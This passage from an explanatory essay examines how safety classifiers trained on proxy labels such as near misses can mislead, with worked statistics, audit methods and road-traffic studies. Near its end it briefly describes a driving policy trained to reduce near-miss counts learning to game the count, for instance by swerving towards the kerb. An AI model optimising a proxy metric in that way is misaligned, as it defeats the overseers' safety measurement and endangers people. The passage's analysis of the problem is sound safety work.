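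The case a = 0 is extreme, because danger occurs exactly where the proxy label is 0. No sensible developer would choose such a proxy. The theorem implies that any reason to trust the target score must come from knowing how the proxy relates to the danger, but it doesn't imply that real proxies are this bad.

### A thousand steps, ten of them dangerous

Large errors are also possible in a less extreme example. A sample of 1,000 steps from a robot's log might include 100 that carry the proxy label and 10 that are truly dangerous.

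| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy label 1 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| Proxy label 0 | 6 | 894 | 900 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Suppose a classifier reproduces the proxy perfectly, giving 1 to the 100 labelled steps and 0 to the rest. Its AUROC, recall and precision against the proxy are all 1. Against real danger, its recall is 40% (4 of the 10 dangerous steps) and its precision is 4% (4 of the 100 flagged steps).

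There are 10 × 990 = 9,900 pairs of a dangerous and a harmless step. The classifier orders 4 × 894 = 3,576 of them correctly and 6 × 96 = 576 wrongly. The other 5,748 are ties, and each counts as half a correct pair. The target AUROC is therefore (3,576 + 2,874) / 9,900, or about 0.65.

That figure depends on the ties. Most classifiers give graded scores, and one could rank all 100 labelled steps above the other 900, which keeps the proxy AUROC at 1, while ordering the steps within each group in any way. If the dangerous steps came top of their groups, the target AUROC would be 0.94. If they came bottom, it would be 0.36. To write this generally, let h be the share of dangerous steps with the proxy label and g the share of harmless steps with it. A classifier that ranks the proxy perfectly then has a target AUROC between

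$$h(1-g) \quad \text{and} \quad 1-(1-h)g$$

Here h is 0.4 and g is 96/990, or about 0.097. The range narrows if the proxy catches more of the dangers and marks fewer harmless steps, but testing a classifier against the proxy label measures neither h nor g.

Xiao gives another bound for classifiers that are not perfect on the proxy. The gap between the proxy and target AUROCs is at most the distance between the score distributions of dangerous cases and proxy positives, plus the distance between those of harmless cases and proxy negatives. Each distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of scores. For the classifier that outputs only 0 and 1, the distances are 0.6 and 0.097, which guarantees a target AUROC of at least 0.30. The true value is 0.65, so the bound is loose, and computing it requires knowing which steps are dangerous.

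### What an assumption about the errors buys

Developers can sometimes use a filter's performance at predicting the proxy label to calculate its performance at detecting danger. To do this, they assume that score and danger are independent given the proxy label, which means that dangerous and harmless steps with the same label have the same distribution of scores.

Suppose the classifier flags 90% of proxy positives and 5% of proxy negatives, and the proxy catches 60% of dangers. Of 100 dangerous steps, 60 carry the proxy label and the classifier flags 54 of them. It also flags 2 of the other 40. Target recall is therefore

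$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.56$$

The same assumption gives a formula for the AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{target}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (h-g)\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{proxy}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

For the thousand-step log, a proxy AUROC of 1 gives a target AUROC of 0.5 + 0.303 × 0.5 = 0.65, as before. Raising the proxy AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 would raise the target AUROC by only 0.015, so the developer would do better to improve the label.

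The independence often fails because the classifier uses details that the proxy ignores. Under the delivery robot's half-metre rule, most near-violations may be slow passes along a hedge, which the classifier can easily predict. The dangerous ones may involve people stepping out of doorways, which it can't predict. If it flags only 20 of the 60 dangers that carry the label and 2 of the other 40, its recall for danger is 22%, instead of the 56% that independence implies. Recall can also be higher than independence implies. A fast pass 0.6 metres from a child looks much like one at 0.4 metres, so a classifier may give both a high score although only one carries the label. If it flags 20 of the 40 dangers that the rule misses, along with 54 of the 60 that carry the label, recall rises to 74%. When dangers are rare, a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate on the proxy label can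 have any recall for danger from 0 to 100%.

The assumption can be too pessimistic, as it was for the text filter. None of the replies to planted instructions contained the phrase, so all had a proxy label of 0. If score and spreading were independent given that label, the AUROC among these replies would be 0.5. Xiao measured 0.716 and 0.790, so the overlap score contains some information about spreading that the phrase doesn't.

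Researchers who study noisy labels often make a different assumption, which is that labelling errors are random within the dangerous and harmless groups. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) derives a linear relation for this case. In terms of AUROC, it is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{proxy}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (\pi - \pi')\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{target}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

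where π is the share of proxy positives that are dangerous, and π′ is the share of proxy negatives that are. As long as π is larger than π′, the classifier with the higher expected proxy AUROC also has the higher target AUROC, so a developer can pick the best classifier without any true labels. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) likewise finds that training for AUROC on randomly flipped labels still leads towards the right ranking. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) proves that the order of classifiers is preserved when some positives have labels and everything else has none.

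These results assume random errors, which fits a faulty sensor better than a badly chosen rule. In the thousand-step log, π is 0.04 and π′ is 6/900, or about 0.007, so if the errors were random, even a perfect danger detector would have a proxy AUROC of only 0.517. A classifier that scores 1 against the proxy therefore disproves the assumption, because random errors can't be predicted that well. A very high AUROC against a proxy known to be often wrong is a sign that the proxy's errors follow a pattern the classifier has learned.

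### When the classifier can recompute the label

A label is easiest to learn when it is a rule applied to the classifier's own inputs. Suppose a script labels a step as 1 when the current distance to an obstacle is below half a metre, and the classifier receives that distance as an input. The classifier only has to learn the cut-off, so its AUROC will be close to 1 whether or not the half-metre threshold is related to injuries.

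Medicine has the same problem. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) examines models trained on labels that a script derives from consensus definitions, such as the criteria for sepsis. If a model's inputs include the measurements used in the definition, it learns only to reconstruct that definition. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) notes that the value of good performance on such labels depends on the quality of the criteria behind them.

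Predicting a future label helps, but consecutive measurements are often nearly the same. If the robot is 0.45 metres from a wall now, it will probably still be within half a metre at the next step. Filling gaps with the last recorded value makes this worse, because the "future" measurement can then be a copy of the present one. A developer can find out how much of a classifier's score comes from this similarity by using the rule's measurement as the classifier. If ranking steps by current distance gives an AUROC of 0.93 and the neural network reaches 0.94, the network is almost no better than current distance at predicting the label.

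A circular label is harmless if the developer only wants a faster version of a slow calculation, such as an exact check for contact between two complicated shapes. Then the goal is high agreement with the label, which the score measures directly.

*Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* recommends either keeping the labelling data out of the classifier's inputs or predicting future measurements and applying the label's definition to them. Keeping the labelling data out can backfire if it removes information the classifier needs. Xiao built 64 pairs of cases with identical requests, retrieved contact details and proposed replies, but a separate policy allowed the reply in one case and forbade it in the other. A filter that read only the text was right in 64 of the 128 cases, and better labels could not have improved that result. Consulting the policy made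 all 128 decisions correct.

### Labels from what happens after the decision

*Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) avoids direct circularity by separating the inputs and the label in time. Its system decides whether to carry out changes that AI planners propose for a mobile network, such as putting a cell to sleep to save energy. A risk model scores each proposal using information available before the change, including how old the planner's data are, whether other proposals conflict with it and how busy the network is.

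The label marks a cell-sleep proposal as unsafe if the network's load afterwards exceeds capacity or users' connection speeds change by more than the service agreement allows. The risk model never receives these later variables, so it can't score well by copying them.

Liu, Ma and Tafazolli also label proposals that the system did not carry out. If they labelled only approved proposals, the data would contain few of the cases that the system rated as risky, and the risk estimates would be least reliable for those cases, where they matter most. Labelling blocked proposals requires a simulator, which can assign them an outcome.

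In these experiments, though, the later variables are partly a modelling device. The simulator draws each unsafe label from a probability that depends on the load and the type of action, and the risk model also receives measures of congestion. A good score therefore probably means the model has recovered much of the simulator's formula for the labels. The simulator also leaves out an important danger. As the paper explains, whether a cell can safely sleep depends on whether its neighbours can take over its users, but in the simulator a sleeping cell lowers only its own load and sends no users to its neighbours.

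The risk estimates can also be wrong within the simulator. For each combination of score range and action type, the system uses a cautious upper limit on the share of unsafe proposals. In held-out runs, one group exceeded its limit of 13.2%, with 16 of its 100 proposals unsafe. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24), but 100 proposals are too few to rule out a real error. The system has not yet been tested on records from real network operators.

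Even with real records, the label would still be a proxy for safety. A brief slowdown within the agreed limit would be labeled safe even if it cut off an emergency call.

### Auditing a random sample

To learn how often the proxy is wrong, a developer needs experts to judge whether each step in a random sample is actually dangerous. If the experts review only the steps that the proxy flags, they can count its false alarms but not the dangers it misses.

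Suppose the proxy marks 10% of a log of 10,000 steps. Experts audit 500 other steps, drawn at random from the same population. The proxy marks 45 of these (9%), and the experts call 20 dangerous (4%). The audit suggests that the proxy rate is 5 points too high, so the corrected rate for the log is

$$10\% + (4\% - 9\%) = 5\%$$

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a software library for it and give the general formula:

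$$\text{corrected rate} = \bar{f}_{\text{log}} + \left(\bar{Y}_{\text{audit}} - \bar{f}_{\text{audit}}\right)$$

Here f is the proxy, Y is the expert's verdict, and a bar marks an average over either the unaudited log or the audited sample. The first term requires no expert verdicts but is biased, and the bracket corrects the bias. The resulting estimate is unbiased however bad the proxy is, but a bad proxy makes it less precise.

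In this example, the full correction is less precise than ignoring the proxy. Say that 15 of the 20 dangerous steps carry the proxy label. The proxy then disagrees with the experts on 35 steps, and those disagreements add more noise than the large log removes. An improved version called PPI++ applies only part of the correction:

$$\text{rate} = 4\% + \lambda\,(10\% - 9\%)$$

Setting λ to 1 applies the full correction, and 0 uses the experts' verdicts alone. The best value depends on how strongly the proxy correlates with those verdicts, and is about 0.3 for these counts.

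| Method | Estimated danger rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | 10% | 9.4% to 10.6% |
| Experts alone | 4% | 2.3% to 5.7% |
| Full correction | 5% | 2.6% to 7.4% |
| PPI++ | 4.3% | 2.8% to 5.8% |

These intervals treat the steps as independent. With a real log, the developer should sample and resample whole episodes, for the reasons given in the previous section. The estimate from the proxy alone has the narrowest interval but is the least accurate, because more data make it more precise without reducing its bias.

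Martinon and colleagues tested the method on R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations between users and AI agents. Experts had judged 52.5% of them risky. The proxy, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged 65.5% risky. The researchers repeatedly hid all but 100 expert labels and tried to recover the experts' overall rate. At 90% confidence, the average interval was 16.4 points wide with the 100 expert labels alone and 13.7 points wide with PPI++. Adding the proxy made the estimate about as precise as one from 143 expert labels alone. Running the correction separately for each of five types of application raised that number to about 157. The proxy's labels alone gave an interval 6.6 points wide, but it almost never contained the experts' overall rate.

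The method requires the audited and unaudited cases to come from the same population. Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 expert labels for the standard intervals, but 50 is too few for rare dangers. If 4% of steps are dangerous, a sample of 50 contains only about two dangerous steps.

To learn whether the classifier finds the dangerous steps, the developer has to compare its alarms with the experts' verdicts, because a corrected danger rate doesn't show this either. If the classifier flagged 12 of the 20 dangerous steps in the audit, its estimated recall would be 60%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 81%.

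Auditing extra flagged steps improves the precision estimate more than the recall estimate. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 of 10,000 steps, and experts audit 250 flagged steps and 250 unflagged ones. They find 10 dangerous steps in the flagged sample, which implies about 40 among all flagged steps. They find 2 in the unflagged sample, where each audited step represents 36, which implies about 72 more. Estimated recall is 40 out of 112, or 36%. If they had found only one dangerous unflagged step, the estimate would have been 53%.

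### When the experts are unsure

The correction treats the experts' verdicts as the truth. If the experts make mistakes, it estimates how often they would call a step dangerous rather than how often steps are dangerous, and the interval does not include the uncertainty about whether the experts are right.

Suppose experts recognise 80% of dangerous steps and wrongly call 2% of harmless ones dangerous. If the true danger rate is p, the rate they report is

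$$e = 0.8p + 0.02(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{e - 0.02}{0.78}$$

A reported rate of 4% then corresponds to a true rate of 2.6%, and the corrected rate of 5% becomes 3.8%. If the experts wrongly marked 4% of harmless steps, they would report 4% even if no step were dangerous. Because nearly all steps are harmless, the experts can raise more false alarms than there are dangerous steps, even if their false alarm rate is low.

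Experts also disagree with one another, as the three people who labelled the drone flights did. Martinon and colleagues note that the quantity to be estimated then becomes the average of a hidden label, which is itself uncertain, instead of the average of a recorded one. Their library does not yet handle this.

A developer can at least report the range of danger rates. Suppose two experts audit the same 500 steps. They agree that 12 are dangerous, and 28, including those 12, get at least one vote for dangerous. Using the full correction, the danger rate is 3.4% if danger requires both votes and 6.6% if one is enough. A third expert could break ties and produce a single rate, but this would not reduce the doubt about the disputed steps.

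Some cases can be checked more objectively by running a simulator many times from an audited state, with the emergency brake switched off, and counting the collisions. This would show how often experts misjudge collisions, but not how often they misjudge harms the simulator leaves out. Records of real crashes, where they exist, provide a stronger check.

### How long an audit stays valid

An audit measures the relation between the proxy and the danger at one time, and that relation can change without a visible sign in the classifier's inputs. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) studies this problem in areas such as card fraud, where the true outcome may arrive weeks or months after the decision. During this wait, which Solozobov calls a "blind period", operators often monitor the inputs and scores, hoping that a drop in performance will show up there.

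Solozobov tested this on 590,540 online transactions from a 182-day period, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple classifier on the first 30 days, then used three kinds of monitor to track the features, the scores and the classifier's uncertainty over the next five 30-day windows. Solozobov then altered the data in known ways. One test added increasing amounts of random noise to three inputs but kept the fraud labels the same. Another relabeled a growing share of fraudulent transactions as "legitimate" without changing the inputs.

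| Change to the data | Windows in which the monitors reacted | F1-score, first window | F1-score, last window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.178 | 0.142 |
| Noise in the inputs | 5 of 5 | 0.179 | 0.123 |
| Changed labels, same inputs | 0 of 5 | 0.162 | 0.008 |

The monitors reacted to the noise in the first window, when the classifier was working as well as before, but never reacted to the changed labels. Solozobov combines the monitors with the age and completeness of the labels into a score from 0 to 1 for how well the available evidence supports decisions. In the last window, the score was 0.294 with the changed labels, the same as with no change, but 0.008 when calculated with the true outcomes.

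The result of 0 out of 5 was inevitable, because the monitors don't use the labels and only the labels had changed. The fall in F1-score also exaggerates how much worse the classifier became, since relabelling made fraud much rarer and the F1-score drops when positives are rare. But monitors of this kind still can't detect a change that affects only the labels, and adding more of them wouldn't help.

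The same problem could arise with a delivery robot if its hospital turned an adult ward into a children's ward. The corridors, distances and number of near-violations might stay the same while more of the close passes became dangerous. Neither the classifier's inputs nor its AUROC against the half-metre rule would show the change.

Solozobov therefore recommends checking true outcomes at intervals shorter than the longest gap in evidence that the operator can tolerate. The size of each check also limits how small a rise in danger a developer can reliably detect. With two independent audits of 500 steps each and a 5% significance level, a developer would detect a rise in the danger rate from 4% to 8% about three-quarters of the time, but a rise from 4% to 6% less than a third of the time.

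## Near misses and real crashes: road traffic

Police record road crashes, so the true outcome eventually becomes available, as it does in card fraud. Researchers can count near misses at a junction and check how closely they are related to the crashes recorded there.

Traffic engineers call a near miss a "conflict", in which two road users come so close that they risk colliding if neither changes speed or direction. In 1968, Perkins and Harris at General Motors began counting conflicts by watching junctions and tallying sudden braking and lane changes. Software now extracts the same information from video, phones and simulators.

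### Time-to-collision and post-encroachment time

For one car behind another, time-to-collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed, assuming that both keep their present speed and direction:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}} = \frac{20\ \text{m}}{10\ \text{m/s}} = 2\ \text{s}$$

Time to collision (TTC) changes from moment to moment, so analysts usually keep the smallest value from each encounter. At junctions, where paths cross and curve, they draw a box around each vehicle and measure the distance between the boxes along the direction of relative motion. If the boxes would miss each other, TTC is infinite.

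Time to collision (TTC) assumes that both vehicles keep a constant speed, so it misses some dangers. A car travelling 5 metres behind a lorry at the same speed has an infinite TTC, although its driver could not stop in time if the lorry braked hard.

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a point and another arriving there. If a turning car clears a crossing 1.2 seconds before a cyclist reaches the same spot, the PET is 1.2 seconds. PET is measured from what happened, unlike time-to-collision (TTC), which is a prediction that assumes nobody reacts.

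The better measure depends on the type of crash. Cars in a queue pass the same points in quick succession, so a short PET between them is normal. Together for Safer Roads' *Video-based Conflict, Speeding, and Crash Correlation in Bellevue (WA) United States* (2020) therefore excludes rear-end crashes. Times Higher Education's *Towards Enhanced Intersection Safety* describes a study of drone videos in which near misses measured by TTC were strongly linked to rear-end crashes before the stop line.

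Near-miss counts also depend on the cut-off, as they did for the drone flights. *How Much Is Too Much?* (Kalantari, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies use time-to-collision (TTC) limits from about 1.5 to 4 seconds and post-encroachment time (PET) limits from 0 to 6 seconds.

### Near misses compared with crash records

In the largest recent comparison, *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) used hard braking as the near miss. They matched hard-braking events from cars running Google's Android Auto with police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many segments as crashes did, so it provides data on many roads with no recent crashes.

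Li and colleagues' regression model controls for traffic volume, road type, ramps and the number of lanes. Road segments with more hard braking had significantly more crashes per mile driven in both Virginia and California, but the relation was much stronger in Virginia. If the model uses natural logarithms, a tenfold higher braking rate was associated with a 70% higher crash rate in Virginia and a 5% higher one in California. Li and colleagues also describe a merge between two Californian freeways that had over 80 crashes in ten years and a hard-braking rate more than 70 times the average for the state's freeways. By the Californian estimate, a road with that much hard braking would have only about 9% more crashes than an otherwise similar road with average braking.

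The braking data come from September 2025 and the crashes from earlier years, so the study does not test whether braking predicts later crashes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the result to causes that stay stable over time, such as road layout and local driving habits. Earlier crashes could also have changed where drivers brake. If a city put a speed camera at a dangerous bend after a series of crashes, drivers might now brake hard for the camera, and the bend would show many past crashes and frequent hard braking even if it had become safe.

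The Bellevue study has the same weakness. It compares one week of video from September 2019 with crashes from the recording period and the three years before it. Among ten intersections, those with higher conflict rates had significantly higher crash rates, but speeding was not significantly related to crashes. The comparison used only the intersections with the most crashes that matched movements visible on camera, so it doesn't show whether conflict rates can distinguish dangerous intersections from safe ones. The company that sells the video software was a partner in the study.

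Other comparisons also found strong relations. C2SMARTER (2024), a transport research centre at New York University, analysed 59,277 near misses across a city and found that they correlated with crash frequency more strongly than any other variable it studied. It estimated about 1,957 near misses per crash. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) reports that, at eight intersections with traffic lights, the ranking by hard braking closely matched the ranking by rear-end crashes over 4.5 years. However, according to Together for Safer Roads, Sayed and Zein found in 1998 that conflicts were strongly related to collisions only at intersections with traffic lights.

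Traffic volume can produce much of the correlation between near misses and crashes, because a busy junction has more of both even if each driver is equally careful. Traffic volume is therefore a natural baseline, as the step number is for robot failures. A stronger study would count near misses at, say, 200 junctions for a year, publish a predicted crash count for each, and compare the predictions with the crashes recorded over the next three years. The predictions would be useful if they were more accurate than predictions from traffic volume and past crashes alone.

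The link between near-crashes and crashes may also be weaker for the worst crashes. In *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), people rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from a large American study of instrumented cars. The paper concludes that near-crashes can inform models of moderate and severe events, but leaves finding better surrogates for extreme crashes to future research.

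When the near misses come from a simulator, their number also depends on which simulator it is. FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008), a report for the US Federal Highway Administration, modelled the same intersections in four commercial and academic traffic simulators. These are the conflicts in the morning peak hour:

| Simulator | Intersection 1 | Intersection 2 | Intersection 3 |
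|---|---|---|---|
| VISSIM | 85 | 181 | 59 |
| AIMSUN | 271 | 997 | 128 |
| Paramics | 427 | 565 | 46 |
| TEXAS | 2,178 | 2,242 | 138 |

For the first intersection, the highest of the four simulators' near-miss counts is 26 times the lowest, so applying a fixed ratio of near misses to crashes would give crash estimates that also differ by a factor of 26. All four simulators rank the three intersections in the same order, although three intersections are too few to prove much and the order may simply follow traffic volume. Still, simulated near misses seem more useful for comparing places than for predicting how many crashes each will have.

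### Extrapolating to a time-to-collision of zero

A fixed ratio also counts a near miss with a time to collision (TTC) of 1.4 seconds the same as one with a TTC of 0.2 seconds. Extreme-value methods account for this difference by fitting a curve to the most severe near misses and extending it to a TTC of zero, which is a crash. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) credits Songchitruksa and Tarko with applying the idea to right-angle crashes in 2006, using post-encroachment time (PET). Fitting the curve requires no crash records, so those records can be used to test the predictions independently.

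*Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) describes two versions. One divides the data into blocks, such as hours, and keeps only the worst near miss in each. The other, called peaks over threshold, keeps every near miss more severe than a chosen threshold.

The peaks-over-threshold version works as follows. Let x be the TTC with a minus sign, so that larger values are more dangerous and a crash means x ≥ 0. Choose a threshold u, for instance −1.5, to keep every near miss with a TTC below 1.5 seconds. For each one, the excess y = x − u measures how far it went beyond the threshold, so a near miss at 0.6 seconds has an excess of 0.9. When the threshold is extreme enough, theory says that the excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

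$$\Pr(Y > y) = \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here σ sets the typical size of the excesses and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than σ/|ξ|. A crash requires an excess of −u, which is 1.5 seconds in the example. The probability that a near miss beyond the threshold is a crash is therefore

$$R = \left(1 - \xi\,\frac{u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

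and the expected number of crashes in T hours is

$$N = n \times \frac{T}{t} \times R$$

where n is the number of near misses beyond the threshold in t hours of observation.

Suppose a camera records 20 such near misses in one hour, and the fit gives ξ = −0.25 and σ = 0.40. Then R is 0.0625⁴, or about 1 in 66,000. A year has 8,760 hours, so the predicted number of crashes a year is 20 × 8,760 × R, or about 2.7.

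Small errors in the fit can change this prediction enormously:

| σ | Predicted crashes a year |
|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.005 |
| 0.40 | 2.7 |
| 0.42 | 23 |

The three curves would look almost the same over the near misses that the camera recorded. They differ in the part nobody has observed.

The formula treats near misses as independent, but one abrupt stop can cause a series of them. The observed traffic must also be typical of the period for which the method predicts crashes. Above all, *Road safety of passing maneuvers* says the process must be smooth enough to extrapolate to unobserved levels. In practice, crashes have to be more severe versions of the recorded near misses. If most near misses involve attentive drivers who brake a little late, while most crashes involve drivers who are looking at their phones and never brake, the near misses may be of little use for predicting crashes.

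### Predicted and recorded crashes in Leeds

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) tested the method at five intersections with traffic lights in Leeds, England, where police recorded 17 crashes between vehicles from 2021 to 2023. The researchers simulated an hour of traffic at each intersection five times, using a neural network to control the cars. The network had been trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. They fitted the extreme-value model to each hour separately and averaged the five predictions, then fitted it to all five hours pooled. They also counted the crashes in the simulation.

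The table shows crashes per year at four of the intersections, lettered as in the paper.

| Intersection | Recorded (95% interval) | Predicted, separate fits | Predicted, pooled fit | Crashes in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 (0.21 to 2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| c | 0.67 (0.08 to 2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
| d | 2.67 (1.15 to 5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| e | 0.33 (0.01 to 1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

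The predictions fell within the interval for the recorded crash rate at all five intersections with separate fits, but at only three with the pooled fit. At intersection c, the pooled curve ends at a time to collision of about 0.2 seconds, so the model assigns zero probability to a crash, although police recorded two.

The researchers also simulated the traffic with the Wiedemann model, a standard set of driving rules. It produced valid fits at only one intersection, where the prediction was zero, and a second rule-based model did no better. The researchers suspect that the default settings caused the poor results, since earlier studies had tuned the Wiedemann model to the intersections they examined. Tuning requires data from an existing road, so it would not help planners assess an unbuilt intersection.

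The intervals are so wide that five correct predictions out of five are only limited evidence for the method. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection would also fall within all five intervals. A guess of 1 for every intersection would have an average error of 0.53, slightly lower than the 0.61 of the separate fits and the 0.56 of the pooled fit. Nobody could have known which number to guess without seeing the records, but predictions tailored to each intersection should do better than a constant. The method did give its highest prediction to intersection d, which had the most crashes.

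The scaling also has two problems. The simulated traffic matches weekday volumes between 8 and 9 in the morning, but the calculation applies the result to all 8,760 hours of the year, which makes the predictions too high. The paper's formula also leaves out n, the number of near misses, which makes the predictions too low. At intersection d, the published parameters for the pooled fit give about 6 crashes a year even without n, compared with the reported 2.11, so the omission does not seem to be a misprint. If the two errors partly cancel, some of the agreement with police records is due to chance.

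The last column of the table is the most troubling for anyone who trains a classifier on near misses. The 47,304 crashes a year at intersection d are extrapolated from 27 crashes in five simulated hours. The extreme-value model used near misses from the same simulation and predicted between two and four crashes a year. That is close to the rate for human drivers in Leeds but more than 10,000 times too low for the simulated drivers. Liu, Prato and Markkula attribute the simulated crashes to a lack of crashes in the training data. The network had apparently learned how people get into near misses but not how they avoid crashing.

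### Ten crashes in a million samples

Despite such failures, near misses are attractive because crashes provide so little data. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, make this case mathematically. Let p be the probability that a sample, such as one moment of driving, contains a crash. In N independent samples, the expected number of crashes is Np, and when p is small the variance is also about Np. The relative standard error of the estimated probability is therefore

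$$\text{relative error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{Np}}{Np} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

With a million samples and a crash probability of 1 in 100,000, the expected number of crashes (Np) is 10 and the relative error is about 32%. Halving that error would take four times as much data. Estimating the crash probability in real driving is harder still, because the paper puts it between one in a billion and one in a million at each moment.

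*Simulating the Unseen* therefore proposes adding near misses to the positive cases. It defines them as samples without a crash in which a model estimates the crash probability to be above a set level. Let α be the probability of such a near miss. The relative error then becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(p+\alpha)}}$$

If α is 1 in 1,000, the data contain about 1,010 positive cases instead of 10, and the error falls to about 3%.

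But this is the error for a different quantity. The larger sample gives a precise estimate of p + α, the probability of a crash or a near miss, which is 101 times the crash probability. To get back to crashes, a researcher has to multiply by the share of positive cases that are crashes:

$$\frac{1{,}010}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{10}{1{,}010} = \frac{10}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

The near misses cancel out, and the relative error returns to 32%, because the estimate still depends on only ten crashes.

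Near misses improve the estimate only if the share of them that become crashes comes from a source other than these ten crashes. If a much larger study had measured that share to within 10%, and the share were the same here, the total relative error would be about 10%. Extreme-value methods also supply the share, by assuming a shape for the tail. In both cases, the extra precision depends on an assumption, and ten crashes are too few to check it. The proposed definition is also hard to apply, because selecting near misses by their crash probability requires a model that already estimates that probability well.

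The argument for using near misses is stronger when the goal is to rank situations by risk. If wet roads and short gaps make both near misses and crashes more likely, a classifier can learn this much better from 1,000 near misses than from ten crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* describes near-miss measures as reliable for ranking relative severity but unreliable for estimating absolute risk, because many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely. The paper also proposes checking whether the places identified as dangerous from near misses match the places where crashes have occurred.

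### The Prentice criterion

A good ranking of places does not establish what will happen when someone changes how cars drive. Li and colleagues cite two conditions for using near-crashes in place of crashes. The two should have similar causes, and they should rise and fall together. Their regression checks only the second condition.

Medical researchers have a stricter condition. They often want to judge a drug by a quick measurement, called a surrogate, instead of waiting to count deaths. In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when this is valid. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. The criterion is

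$$\Pr(T \mid S, Z) = \Pr(T \mid S)$$

Prentice required that, once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't improve our prediction of the true outcome. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome must therefore show up in the surrogate. Prentice also required the surrogate to be related to the outcome, since otherwise a meaningless measurement could pass.

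The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the best-known case of a surrogate that failed. Heart-attack survivors who had many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, hoping to prevent those deaths. The trial gave such drugs to survivors and generally randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, so treatment had already succeeded on the surrogate before the main comparison began.

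Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). If the drugs' only effect had been to suppress extra beats, the death rate should have fallen. Instead, it was 2.4 times as high as with the placebo, probably because the drugs could themselves trigger fatal rhythms.

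Patients with more extra beats did die more often, but this earlier correlation came from patients who were not taking these drugs, so it could not show what the drugs would do.

### A new driver on the same road

For a self-driving car, the treatment is a new driving policy, the surrogate is the number of near misses, and the true outcome is the number of crashes. The criterion requires that two policies with the same number of near misses also have the same crash risk. The simulated drivers in Leeds fail this criterion because they crashed thousands of times as often as human drivers, even though their near misses were similar.

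A policy can violate the criterion while its near-miss count improves:

| | Near misses per million miles | Share that become crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 2 |
| New policy | 600 | 1 in 200 | 3 |

The new policy has 40% fewer near misses and 50% more crashes. This could happen if the new policy kept longer gaps in ordinary traffic but reacted later when another car pulled out unexpectedly. A classifier trained on the old policy's near misses would give the new policy lower risk scores on average, and the classifier's AUROC for near misses might stay as high as before.

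Near-miss counts can also overstate risk. A computer that reacts in a tenth of a second might safely accept a time to collision (TTC) that would be dangerous for a person. It could have more near misses than a human driver but fewer crashes, and developers who judged it by near misses would reject the safer driver.

The risk is greatest when developers train the policy to reduce the near-miss count. If the count includes only near misses between vehicles, the policy can lower it by swerving towards the kerb. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) also measures vehicles' near misses with infrastructure, which would catch some of these cases. But every count leaves out some events, and a policy trained to reduce the count can learn to do so in ways that make those events more frequent.

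Even a small number of real crashes can make the labels more realistic. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) first labelled everyday driving with a formula that uses TTC and similar measures to compare a driver's actual movement with what would have happened if the driver had simply carried on. A movement was labelled "unsafe" if it made the situation worse by more than a set amount. They chose that amount to make the safe, neutral and unsafe classes about equally large, so roughly a third of the movements counted as unsafe whatever the actual danger. They then refined their model on about 144 crash scenes from surveillance video and used it to generate difficult traffic for training other driving programs. Those programs' success rates rose by an average of 9.2% in simulation. The result supports using real crashes in training but does not establish that the model's "unsafe" class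 predicts crashes on the road.

To check the Prentice criterion for a new policy, researchers need data on both near misses and crashes under that policy. By the time they have enough crashes for a convincing check, they can compare crash rates directly.

### What a direct crash comparison takes

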